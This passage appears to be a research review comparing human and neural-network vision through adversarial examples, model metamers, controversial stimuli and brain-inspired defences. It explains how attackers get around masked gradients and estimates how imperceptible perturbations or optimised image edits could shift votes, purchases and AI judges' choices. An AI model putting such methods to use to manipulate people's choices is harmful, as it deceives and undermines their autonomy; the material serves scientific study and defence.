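The attack changes both the network's answer and the person's, so a transfer experiment would succeed. Yet the network clearly classifies the last picture as a dog, while the person clearly sees a crab. If pictures were spread evenly across all directions, the network and the person would disagree about a fifth of them.

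Ordinary photographs would rarely expose a difference between how people and models recognize objects, because a real crab has both the outline and the texture of a crab. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Such a network could classify new photographs well while having little in common with human vision.

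In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, people and eight ImageNet classifiers judged generated images that ran from duck to rabbit. The classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier in the series than people did, and most switched more abruptly. Nobody had optimised these images against the classifiers, although quirks of the image generator may explain part of the difference. Researchers have to search for images that produce larger disagreements.

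### Model metamers

A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as another image, though the two may look different to people. The term comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because they have the same effect on the eye. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers in three steps:

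1. They ran a photograph $x$ through a network and recorded the activity $a(x)$ at one stage.
2. They ran an image of random noise, $x'$, through the same network.
3. They adjusted the pixels of $x'$ by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, to minimise the difference in activity:

$$\frac{\|a(x') - a(x)\|}{\|a(x)\|}$$

The researchers kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the activity it produced at the chosen stage was far closer to the photograph's than the activities for two random training images were to each other. In a network that passes signals in one direction, later stages depend only on the activity at the chosen stage, so they match too.

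A model's early stages keep most of the picture, so their metamers look much like the original. Later stages discard detail, as any recognition system must to treat a dog on the left and a dog on the right as the same thing. Showing people a later-stage metamer tests whether they need the discarded detail. If they don't, they should still recognise the dog.

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the object in each image. Asking whether two images looked identical would have been a stricter test, but people can use any difference their visual system registers to tell images apart. A network trained only to name objects would fail that test because it can ignore details that don't matter for naming. Participants saw each image, followed by a mask, and chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time.

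People easily recognised metamers from early stages. In all ten standard networks, recognition then fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no reliable pattern. The networks included those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural responses.

Metamers from the late stages of four networks trained without category labels were equally unrecognisable, so labelled training was not the cause. Training on pictures with altered textures also made no difference, which rules out a reliance on texture.

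Because the search starts from noise, it presumably misses many recognisable pictures that, like the original photograph, would also produce the right activity. The experiment shows that a network treats some noise-like images exactly as it treats a dog, but it can't show what share of the images the network treats as dogs look like noise. The result still fits the estimate by Salvatore and colleagues that a standard network's categories extend in almost every possible direction.

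### Adversarial training and quirks of single networks

Every version of adversarial training that Feather and colleagues tried made the metamers more recognisable, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Making the metamers of a standard network smoother helped a little, but less than adversarial training did. People still recognised metamers from the late layers of adversarially trained networks less often than they recognised photographs.

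More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted attacks about equally well, but people found the metamers of one much easier to recognise. That version smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, while the other had a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex.

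When Feather and colleagues tested other networks on one network's metamers, those networks, like people, usually failed to recognise the ones from the late stages of a standard network. Across 219 stages of many networks, people were better at recognising the metamers that other networks also recognised. Much of the gap between people and a network therefore comes from quirks of that one network. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks, which may be another reason adversarially trained guide models work better on people.

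How accurately a network predicted activity in the ventral stream was a poor guide to how well people recognized its metamers. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest and not significant. This agrees with the monkey experiments in which two networks predicted neurons' responses equally well but differed greatly in their ability to control those responses.

A network can't be a full account of human recognition if people don't recognise its metamers, but passing this test is only weak evidence that a network recognises things as people do. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that output every picture unchanged would have perfectly recognisable metamers, even though it would recognise nothing.

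### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models give confidently different answers, which people then judge. Golan and colleagues introduced the method with handwritten digits. To find an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B reads as a 3, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of a score:

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

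Each model gives every digit a separate probability, so it can report several digits or none. Suppose model A gives 95% to "7" and 2% to "3", while model B gives 80% to "3" and 10% to "7". The score is the smallest of the probabilities the models give their own digits (0.95 and 0.80) and one minus the probabilities they give each other's digits (0.98 and 0.90), which is 0.80. If both models gave 95% to "7", the score could not exceed 0.05. The researchers accepted images that scored at least 0.75.

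If model A classifies an image as a 7 and model B classifies it as a 3, a person who sees a 7 gives evidence against B, and one who sees a 3 gives evidence against A. An answer of neither is evidence against both. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know the correct answer in advance. This avoids a problem with large perturbations, where an answer counts as a mistake only if the altered image still shows the original object.

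Ideally, an experimenter would choose the images for which people's responses are expected to reveal the most about which model is right. Golan and colleagues found this too difficult to calculate for deep networks, so they used the simpler score instead. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte that connects the two approaches.

In the digit experiment, 30 people viewed 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits. A second experiment involved 60 people and seven models that classify small colour photographs.

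Most of the models were discriminative, trained only to assign labels to images. Images made to have two of these models disagree usually looked like no digit at all. Other models were generative. They had learned what images of each digit look like, and chose the digit most likely to have produced the image. A generative model best predicted people's ratings of digits. For the colour photographs, the best predictor was a hybrid model trained both to assign labels and to estimate how plausible an image is. Adversarially trained networks came second, and did not differ significantly from the hybrid on the controversial images alone.

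In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision combines fast discriminative recognition with generative computation. He may be right, but the evidence comes from a handful of models and two simple tasks. The winning models were also worse than some discriminative ones at predicting people's answers to ordinary images, which would not happen if they worked the way people do.

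None of the models reached the noise ceiling, which is the best agreement with human answers that a model could achieve, given how much people differ from one another. Researchers usually estimate a lower bound for it by predicting each person's answers from everyone else's, and an upper bound by finding the single set of predictions that best fits the whole group, including that person.

### Images that split adversarially trained classifiers

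When both competing models in the digit experiments were adversarially trained, the images often showed nothing that people could recognise. That is a failure of the models, but classifiers learn to tell objects apart, not to tell objects from patterns that show no object, so a fairer test needs images that people can sort into categories.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues searched for such images with BigGAN, a network that draws pictures resembling ImageNet photographs. BigGAN's input was a list of 130 numbers, two of which set the mixture of the two target categories. The loss was in effect the one that Wei and colleagues used to make two digit classifiers disagree. For classifiers 1 and 2 and categories $A$ and $B$, it is

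$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_1(A) - \log p_2(B)$$

If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, the loss is 2.31, so success with one classifier can't make up for failure with the other. In each of up to 500 rounds, the search drew 22 images, measured the loss for each, and shifted towards the inputs that had produced the lowest losses. It used no gradients.

The four classifiers were among the most robust available for ImageNet. Two were convolutional networks and two were transformers, and all had undergone adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 4 levels out of 255. The researchers used eight categories, including lion, tailed frog, race car and container ship. They kept three images for each pair of classifiers and each ordered pair of categories, for a total of 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

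Sixty people passed the quality checks. Each judged 168 images with no time limit, choosing between the two target categories and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image.

| Classifier | Agreement with people on images that targeted it |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 50.8% |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 49.3% |
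| ViT-B (transformer) | 48.6% |
| Majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. The last row is a conservative lower bound on the noise ceiling, found by predicting each person's answer from the majority choice of the other nine. If eight of ten people choose "frog", this method predicts eight of the ten answers correctly. If the vote splits five to five, each person's answer is the minority choice among the other nine, so the method predicts none correctly, whereas a model would get half.

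The classifiers did no better on the clearest images. When all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers' agreement with them ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. For answers that people marked as certain, it ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%, though other people's votes predicted about 93% of these answers. A measure that also took confidence into account showed a weak relationship between people and the two convolutional networks, with scores of 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. The transformers' scores did not differ reliably from zero.

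### Whether the design forced agreement down to chance

The four percentages average exactly 50%, which the design made almost inevitable. The two targeted classifiers always favored different categories, and people had to choose one of the two, so every answer agreed with one classifier and disagreed with the other. An individual classifier could still have scored above 50% if people had agreed with it more often than with the others.

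Reznik and colleagues simulated the results they would expect if the average person had the same preferences as one of the four classifiers. They generated answers from 60 artificial participants, adding enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people. The chosen classifier agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers on images that targeted it, depending on which classifier they chose. The other three would have had to average about 38% agreement. In the real data, no classifier was reliably closer to people than the others.

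The 50% figure does not measure how often a classifier and a person disagree in general. If someone searched for pictures on which two particular people disagree, everyone else would side with each of them about half the time on average, even if the two agreed on 999 of every 1,000 pictures overall. The stronger evidence against the classifiers is that people mostly agreed with one another about these images, so on each clear one, a robust classifier strongly preferred a category that most people rejected.

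Classifiers that the images did not target give a better estimate of the general gap between people and models. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 64.6% to 72.0% of answers to images made for the other three. The researchers tested 17 more adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-percentage-point difference was well outside the margin of error. Pairs of the 17 models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time.

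This comparison still favours people somewhat. The researchers selected images that divided robust classifiers, not images that divided people, and similar classifiers are likely to find the same images difficult. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs.

Among the 17 models, agreement with people did not rise significantly with size, accuracy on unaltered photographs or accuracy under attack. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. With so few models, a correlation would need to be nearly 0.5 to be significant, so the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. All 17 models were adversarially trained, so the result does not rule out a benefit from adversarial training. The result does give no reason to expect higher-ranked models to agree more with people.

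### Why nobody can target one person in the same way

If researchers could run the same search on a person, they might also find quirks that nobody else shares. In that case, the failures of the targeted classifiers might be normal for any recognition system. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

This search is hard to run on a person because it takes so many trials, as does any search without a guide model. A single run can require 22 × 500 = 11,000 judgements. The study's participants took about six seconds per image, so producing one candidate image would take about 18 hours. A classifier also outputs a probability each time, which lets the search detect a change from 0.1% to 0.2%. A person gives only one answer per trial, so measuring such a change would take thousands of repetitions. Making metamers for a person is even less feasible, because it requires a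 complete record of activity at some stage of the brain and a way to calculate how each pixel affects that activity.

Using a model to stand in for a person can reduce the number of judgements people have to make, but an attack on the model finds the model's quirks as well as the person's. Wei and colleagues had modest success with networks fitted to individual people's answers about digits. Training on the whole group's answers did improve the networks' predictions of which digits people would disagree about. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74.

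Feather and colleagues argue against the idea that people have quirks as strong as those of networks. Adversarial training and better smoothing both reduced the networks' quirks, so a recognition system doesn't need so many. People plausibly have fewer, but only experiments on people could show that.

### Images that a network recognises and people do not

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, published in July 2026, Borji reversed the usual attack. The perturbation had to be larger than a set minimum, and the network still had to give the image its original, correct label. The algorithm lowered the loss for that label at each step and increased the perturbation again whenever the image came too close to the original photograph.

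Borji tested the results on five people, using the task with a "Cannot tell" button. They gave 260 usable judgements of small CIFAR-10 pictures.

| L2 length of the change | People's accuracy, perturbed to keep the label | People's accuracy, random noise | Network's accuracy on the perturbed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 100% |
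| 16 | 8% | 5% | 100% |

These pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so a perturbation of length 16, if spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 74 levels out of 255. The 8% figure is one correct answer out of 12. With so few judgements, the exact numbers are unreliable, but the fall is too steep to be due to chance.

People did about as badly with random noise, so the perturbation did not need to exploit human vision specifically. A change that large hides the object anyway. The network's performance is more surprising, because the search had added a pattern that only the network could recognize. Even an adversarially trained network, which classified 45% of pictures correctly under ordinary attacks, kept its original label on every one of these pictures.

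The patterns, like metamers, were often specific to one network. On ImageNet photographs, a second network still labeled about a tenth of the pictures correctly at a moderate perturbation size and none at the largest. Borji used other networks in place of people for the larger comparisons. Their failures don't show how people would do, because a network can fail to recognize an object that people see.

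### Sounds that separate two models of hearing

Feather and colleagues also made metamers from networks that recognise spoken words, and people could not understand the ones made from the networks' late stages. Adversarial training made these metamers easier to understand too, especially when the perturbations changed the network's simulation of the ear's output rather than the sound wave itself.

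Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, applied the idea to brain activity. They used a standard speech network and an adversarially trained version to predict fMRI responses in the auditory cortex. With natural sounds, the two networks' predictions were almost equally accurate and nearly identical, so no recording of responses to those sounds could have shown which network was better.

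The researchers then created sounds for which the predictions differed. Let $s_i$ and $r_i$ be the responses that the standard and robust networks predict for voxel $i$ across the set of sounds. The algorithm adjusted the sounds to minimise

$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{cov}(s_i, r_i)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{var}(s_i)-V_i\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{var}(r_i)-V_i\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. The other terms keep the predicted responses varied enough for a scanner to measure, with the target $V_i$ set at five times the variance for natural sounds. One set of sounds separated the predictions throughout the auditory cortex, including in people whose data were not used to design the sounds.

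Six new participants listened to the sounds in a scanner. The robust network predicted their responses slightly better than it predicted responses to natural sounds, while the standard network's accuracy fell almost to zero. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026), in *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, report that the robust network did better in every region they tested. The evidence is limited to six people and one pair of networks, but the difference was large and appeared across nearly the whole auditory cortex.

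### How disagreement fits with successful transfer

Adversarially trained networks did well in the hearing experiment and badly in the one with generated images, largely because the two experiments compared them with different networks. Skrill and colleagues compared a robust network with a standard one, while Reznik and colleagues compared robust classifiers with each other. A network can be much closer to people than a standard network and still draw many category boundaries in the wrong place.

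Adversarial training does little to help a network with those boundaries. It keeps the network's classifications stable within a small distance of the training photographs but does not constrain them for images farther away. BigGAN could generate images well beyond that distance, and people still sorted most of them consistently.

Experiments on transfer also test agreement between people and networks in only one direction. When Gaziv and colleagues altered a photograph until a robust network labelled it a crab, people often saw a crab too, so many of the pictures that the network calls crabs also look like crabs to people. This does not show that the network would recognise the pictures that people call crabs, because the method never produces a picture that the network would reject.

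Gaziv and colleagues' most effective network for generating images had received adversarial training with an L2 budget of 3, while all the classifiers in the BigGAN experiment came from training designed for a limit on the change to each pixel. Nobody seems to have tested Gaziv and colleagues' network on controversial images. If its classifications matched people's far more often than those of the networks it was paired with, the type of adversarial training would matter more than the results so far suggest. If it also scored about 50%, a network that can be used to change what people see would still classify many other images differently from them.

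## Networks made more brain-like and tested for robustness

If some feature of biological vision protects people from adversarial images, adding it to a network should make the network harder to fool. Researchers have tried adding features modelled on the visual cortex, the retina, the slow development of infant vision, and the way the visual system represents movement. Nearly all the modified networks resisted attacks better, but some of the attacks were very weak, and one gain disappeared when the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

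### A simulated primary visual cortex

*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt, began by comparing 30 networks. Those that better predicted the responses of neurons in macaque V1 also resisted weak attacks better (r = 0.85). The three adversarially trained networks predicted V1 responses best, although they were not trained on neural data.

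The team then replaced the first block of ResNet50 with a fixed model of V1. At each location in the picture, 512 simulated cells respond to stripes of particular angles and widths, which the researchers sampled from measurements of primate neurons. Half are "simple" cells, which need the stripes to be in the right position, and half are "complex" cells, which respond wherever the stripes fall within their area. The model then adds noise to each response $r$:

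$$\tilde r = r + \sqrt{r}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The responses of real neurons vary in roughly this way when an animal sees the same picture repeatedly. For an average response of 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, nearly twice the response. The rest of the network learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs.

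| Network | Unaltered photographs | White-box attacks | Noise, blur, weather and similar damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| With the V1 front end | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet50 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |

On this measure, the network with the front end matched the adversarially trained network and lost less accuracy on unaltered photographs. But the white-box figure is an average over six very small attacks. The weakest of those with a per-pixel limit changed each value by at most a quarter of a level out of 255, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. At 1 level, the network with the front end got about 30% right. At 4 levels, the limit used in the adversarial training, it was close to chance. People are barely affected even at 2 levels, so a simulated V1 explains little of the difference between people and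 networks.

The noise contributed most to the model's robustness. Removing it lowered white-box accuracy by 31 points, compared with 4.5 points for removing the complex cells and 3.8 for removing the finest stripes. However, adding noise alone to a standard ResNet50 produced less than half of the full model's overall improvement. When the researchers switched the noise off during the attack, the network kept more than half of its gain, which suggests that training with noise had made the later layers learn more robust features.

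Other results weaken the link between robustness and similarity to the brain. Choosing the stripes evenly, instead of in the proportions found in V1, made no measurable difference to white-box accuracy. The versions with and without noise predicted V1 responses about equally well, though their robustness differed greatly. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) re-examined the front end and, as its title indicates, favours wavelets, which are general mathematical filters rather than a model of the monkey brain.

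Dapello and colleagues measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the network's remaining mistakes resembled people's. A later extension, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), simulated visual processing before V1, but it focused mainly on common image corruption rather than adversarial attacks.

### Training a network to match IT

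Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, turned to the other end of the ventral stream. They trained networks to make their internal activity resemble recordings from macaque IT. Their measure of resemblance was centred kernel alignment, which is high when two systems treat the same pairs of pictures as similar. In its simplest form, it is

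$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

The matrices $X$ and $Y$ contain the responses of the network and the neurons, with one row per picture and the average response subtracted. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means the two sets of responses match apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 means they are unrelated.

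The researchers tested the networks on monkeys and pictures left out of training. They also attacked the networks with projected gradient descent and compared the networks' errors with people's on each picture. Training on IT improved both robustness and agreement with people. But *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* found robust classifiers that disagreed with people on many images.

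Robustness also does not always make a network more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared networks with macaque V4 and IT by decoding category judgements from each. Nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkeys than standard networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to the standard networks. This contrasts with the V1 result, perhaps because the brain areas and the measures differ. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also found that only certain measures of human or brain alignment were good indicators of robustness.

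Copying IT may also improve robustness only up to a point. If the IT sites that Guo and colleagues measured are typical, a perfect copy of IT would be no more robust, site by site, than an adversarially trained network already is.

### A simulated retina and the problem of hidden gradients

*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, posted in April 2026, tests the filtering hypothesis with a model of gap junctions, the electrical connections between neighbouring retinal cells. The model has one light-sensitive cell for each pixel, and the voltage $V_i$ of cell $i$ follows

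$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g\,(V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

The current $I_i$ depends on the pixel's brightness, $c$ is the cell's capacitance, and the term with $g_L$ returns the cell to its resting voltage $E_L$. The sum pulls each cell towards its neighbours with strength $g$, so an isolated bright pixel fades while a large bright patch survives. After simulating 300 milliseconds, the model passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary classifier.

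The researchers attacked grey versions of the CIFAR-10 pictures using projected gradient descent, limiting changes to about 8 pixel levels. Three networks with the filter classified 48%, 68% and 44% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with about 10% for networks protected by JPEG compression or coarser pixel values. Adding training on noisy pictures raised the scores to 83%, 69% and 85%. The filter also outperformed adversarial training.

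However, the researchers had computed these attacks without accounting for the filter. When they rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network so that gradients could pass through it, the same attack methods succeeded with perturbations like those that fool an unprotected network. The researchers suggest that human vision has an advantage here because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. But an attacker with a good enough mathematical model of the retina wouldn't need that feedback, because they could compute gradients through the model, as the researchers did with their filter.

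This is a standard pitfall in testing defences. Take the four-pixel cat classifier again, with the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 2x_4$, and suppose that it first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to any pixel now leaves the score exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent never gets started. Yet the classifier is easier to fool than before:

| | Pixel values the classifier uses | Score |
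|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Each pixel shifted by 0.06, no rounding | 0.64, 0.36, 0.44, 0.46 | −0.28 |
| Same shift, with rounding | 0.60, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 | −0.60 |

An attacker can get around the rounding by ignoring it when computing the gradient and restoring it when testing the result. Noise makes each gradient point in a slightly different direction, so the attacker can compute several gradients at every step and follow their average.

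Dapello and colleagues adapted their attacks in this way. Averaging ten gradients per step lowered the V1 network's white-box accuracy only from 52.8% to 51.1%. A more intensive search at a budget of 1 level, with up to 128 gradients per step, lowered accuracy from 29% to 26%, compared with 0.8% for the standard network. They also checked that accuracy eventually fell to zero as the budget grew. If it had levelled off above zero, the attack would probably have been missing errors. The V1 network's gain therefore seems genuine, though it is confined to small perturbations.

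### Training that follows infant vision

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, kept standard network designs and changed what the networks saw during training. Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. The researchers combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training pictures to match, starting with a newborn's view and gradually adding detail. For colour, they mixed a grey version of each picture with the original:

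$$I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

The colour sensitivity $S_t$ rises from 0 to 1 with simulated age $t$. To simulate contrast sensitivity, the researchers split each picture into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and removed those too low in contrast for someone of that age to see.

All the tests used sharp, full-colour pictures, with no filter in front of the network that could hide its gradients. Accuracy was 39% under the strongest projected gradient descent attack, compared with 11% after ordinary training. Under the single-step fast gradient sign method, it was 40%, compared with 17%. But the largest perturbation allowed in both tests was 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is about a quarter of a pixel level on the 0 to 255 scale and a sixteenth of the common 4-level limit. The results therefore provide little evidence about robustness to perturbations of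 the size that researchers have tested on people.

Adversarially trained versions also did well against white-box attacks. Lu and colleagues found that their own method generalised better to noise, with about twice the accuracy when random pixels turned black or white, and needed less than a quarter of the computing time. They describe the noise tests as black-box attacks, but random noise isn't designed to exploit a network's weaknesses.

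The evidence for more human-like behaviour is stronger. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary network chose the shape in 34% of the cases where it chose one of the two. The developmental version chose the shape in 83%, though its ordinary accuracy was about 4 points lower. Adults choose the shape about 96% of the time. Limits on contrast contributed more to both shape bias and robustness than limits on sharpness or colour did. Presenting the stages in random order weakened the shape bias, but this does not establish that the order matters for resisting attacks.

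### Straighter paths through video

The frames of a video trace a path through the space of possible pixel values, usually a very crooked one. Experiments on people and on macaque V1 found that the visual system represents the same frames along a straighter path, which should make the next frame easier to predict. If $v_t$ is the change in a network's activity between one frame and the next, the curvature at that point is the angle between successive changes:

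$$c_t = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v_t \cdot v_{t+1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t+1}\|}\right)$$

Activity that moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0) has a curvature of 0 degrees. If it ends at (1, 1) instead, the curvature is 90 degrees.

Harrington, DuTell and colleagues measured how straight a path video frames follow through the representations of existing networks. They reported the results in *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, posted in October 2026 but first presented at a conference several years earlier. Adversarially trained object classifiers produced straighter paths than standard ones. Among adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, those that straightened video more also better resisted an improved version of projected gradient descent. But in the later layers of a network with a simulated V1 at the front, paths were more crooked than in the raw video. That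 network still resists small attacks, so a network can gain some robustness without straight paths.

Those measurements can't show whether straightening itself protects a network. In *Learning predictable and robust neural representations by straightening image sequences*, Niu, Savin and Simoncelli (2024) tested this by training networks to make their paths straighter. They turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into a three-frame sequence by moving or resizing the view and gradually changing the colours. The loss rewarded small angles between successive changes in the network's response, and extra terms stopped the network from responding the same way to every picture. The comparison network learned to respond similarly to every frame in a sequence.

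The attack was projected gradient descent with an L2 limit and 500 steps, enough for the search to converge. The straightened network was substantially more accurate at every limit tested, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Adding the straightening loss to four other training methods also improved their robustness. Niu and colleagues present the gains as curves and do not give a single before-and-after figure. They describe the results as similar to those of adversarial training, but they did not run the same test on an adversarially trained network.

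### From a protected network to a protected person

A change that makes a network more robust doesn't necessarily resemble anything that protects people. Adversarial training, for example, makes networks more robust, but nobody learns to see by studying pictures optimised to fool them. Conversely, a retinal filter might do nothing for a network and still help a person, if the human cortex can use the filtered signal in ways that the network's later layers can't.

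These experiments can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce some robustness in a particular network against particular attacks. To connect the mechanism with people, researchers need a prediction about human behaviour, which they could get by using the modified networks as guide models. If a V1 front end makes a network's weaknesses more like ours, perturbations designed on that network should sway people more than equally large ones designed on the same network without the front end. Veerabadran and colleagues' guide models with simulated retinal blur showed no clear advantage of this kind.

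The developmental account suggests a test that doesn't need a guide model with special features. Some children are born with cataracts and gain clear sight only after surgery, so they miss part of the usual progression from blurred to sharp vision. Lu and colleagues note that these children can have lasting difficulty recognising how the parts of an object are arranged. If early blurred vision also protects people from adversarial perturbations, these children should, as adults, show a larger bias than other people in the paired-picture task. Researchers would have to match the groups for current eyesight, because someone who can't see the fine detail of a perturbation might resist it for that reason alone.

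## Risks to people and the case for AI safety research

Researchers build retinal filters and simulated visual cortices to protect networks from adversarial images. Whether people need protection too depends on what a small perceptual bias can do outside the laboratory. Veerabadran and colleagues raised this question at the end of their study. Their argument has four premises:

1. Perturbations that look like harmless noise bias people's choices.
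2. An attacker can aim the bias at a chosen category.
3. A computer can produce the perturbations automatically, for any number of pictures.
4. An effect that is weak in each person can be reliable across a population.

They conclude that somebody might use perturbations in daily life to bias what people perceive or choose, but acknowledge that they did not test this. Elsayed and Mozer claim only that the findings raise critical questions for safety and security research.

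The evidence for a bias is good, but only for one kind of task. People had to pick one of two nearly identical pictures, and at the smallest budget they chose the target 52% of the time. The evidence that the bias can be aimed is weaker, because the targets in the best-controlled experiment were always an animal and a manufactured object. Automatic production is the easiest premise to accept, because someone who has the guide models needs only computing time to alter another photograph. However, websites usually resize and compress uploaded pictures, which might remove a perturbation of 2 levels.

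Veerabadran and colleagues also cite research on priming, in which something a person has just seen influences their later thoughts without their noticing the connection. This research is weak support because other laboratories repeated several well-known priming experiments and failed to reproduce the results.

### What a 2-point shift does to a million choices

Suppose a million people each choose between two options that they like equally. Without any influence, about 500,000 choose each option, and chance moves that number by around 500 either way. If a perturbation raises the share choosing one option from 50% to 52%, that option gains 20,000 choices, which is 40 times the typical chance variation. The effect on the population is therefore very reliable, even though nobody could detect it in one person.

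The calculation assumes that everyone starts out indifferent. Signal detection theory shows what happens otherwise. In a paired comparison, a rate of 52% corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations in the evidence that decides the choice. If the same small shift applies to someone who would otherwise choose the target with probability $p$, the new probability is

$$p' = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + 0.05\big)$$

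| Chance of choosing the target without the perturbation | Chance with it | Extra choices per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 9,100 |
| 1% | 1.14% | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.118% | 180 |

Voters in a close election may be evenly split even though each firmly prefers one candidate. If each voter would pick their preferred candidate 99.9% of the time, the perturbation would move about 170 votes in a million, compared with 20,000 if every voter were indifferent. If 5% of voters had no preference, it would move about 1,000 more. That could decide an extremely close election, but a rival campaign could use the same technique and cancel most of the gain.

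These figures are also too high, because they are based on the assumption that a perturbation would sway a vote or a purchase as much as it swayed answers to "which picture looks more like a cat?" The participants had no stake in the answer and only the pictures to judge by. A shopper also considers price, reviews and past experience, which a perturbation doesn't change.

A bias might also add up when the same person is exposed repeatedly, but only if each exposure has a lasting effect. The experiments measured choices while the pictures were still on the screen, so they provide no evidence about lasting effects.

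### From "more cat-like" to trust and preference

An attack that makes a politician's photograph look slightly more like a cat would be of little use. Veerabadran and colleagues recognise this, and leave open whether perturbations could target an impression such as trustworthiness. Such an attack might work because people judging whether to trust a stranger have little to go on besides the face, so they may be closer to indifference than people looking at a vase. But people disagree far more about which faces look trustworthy than about which animals are cats, so a guide model has a less consistent pattern to learn.

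Experiments on first impressions of faces have used visible edits. *Subjective Face Transform using Human First Impressions* (2023) presents a method for editing faces to change how trustworthy, dominant or attractive they look. To check the edits, the researchers recruited 54 people and had three of them judge which face in each pair had more of the intended quality. The design resembles the paired comparison of vases, but the edits can change facial features, so the results can't show whether a faint pixel pattern would have the same effect.

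Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, studied choices. They started with 100 pictures each of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, and searched for edits that made vision-language models more likely to choose them. In their own search method, each round went roughly as follows:

1. An image-editing model produced two versions of a picture from written instructions, such as a request for different lighting or a new background.
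2. Another AI model, acting as several judges, compared the versions in both orders. The researchers discarded any judgement that changed with the order.
3. A language model used the judges' comments to rewrite the losing version's instructions.
4. The search stopped when neither version had a clear advantage.

The instructions told the editing model to keep the product, house or person the same. The edited pictures were chosen significantly more often across nine leading models. They also significantly shifted people's choices in experiments with 154 participants.

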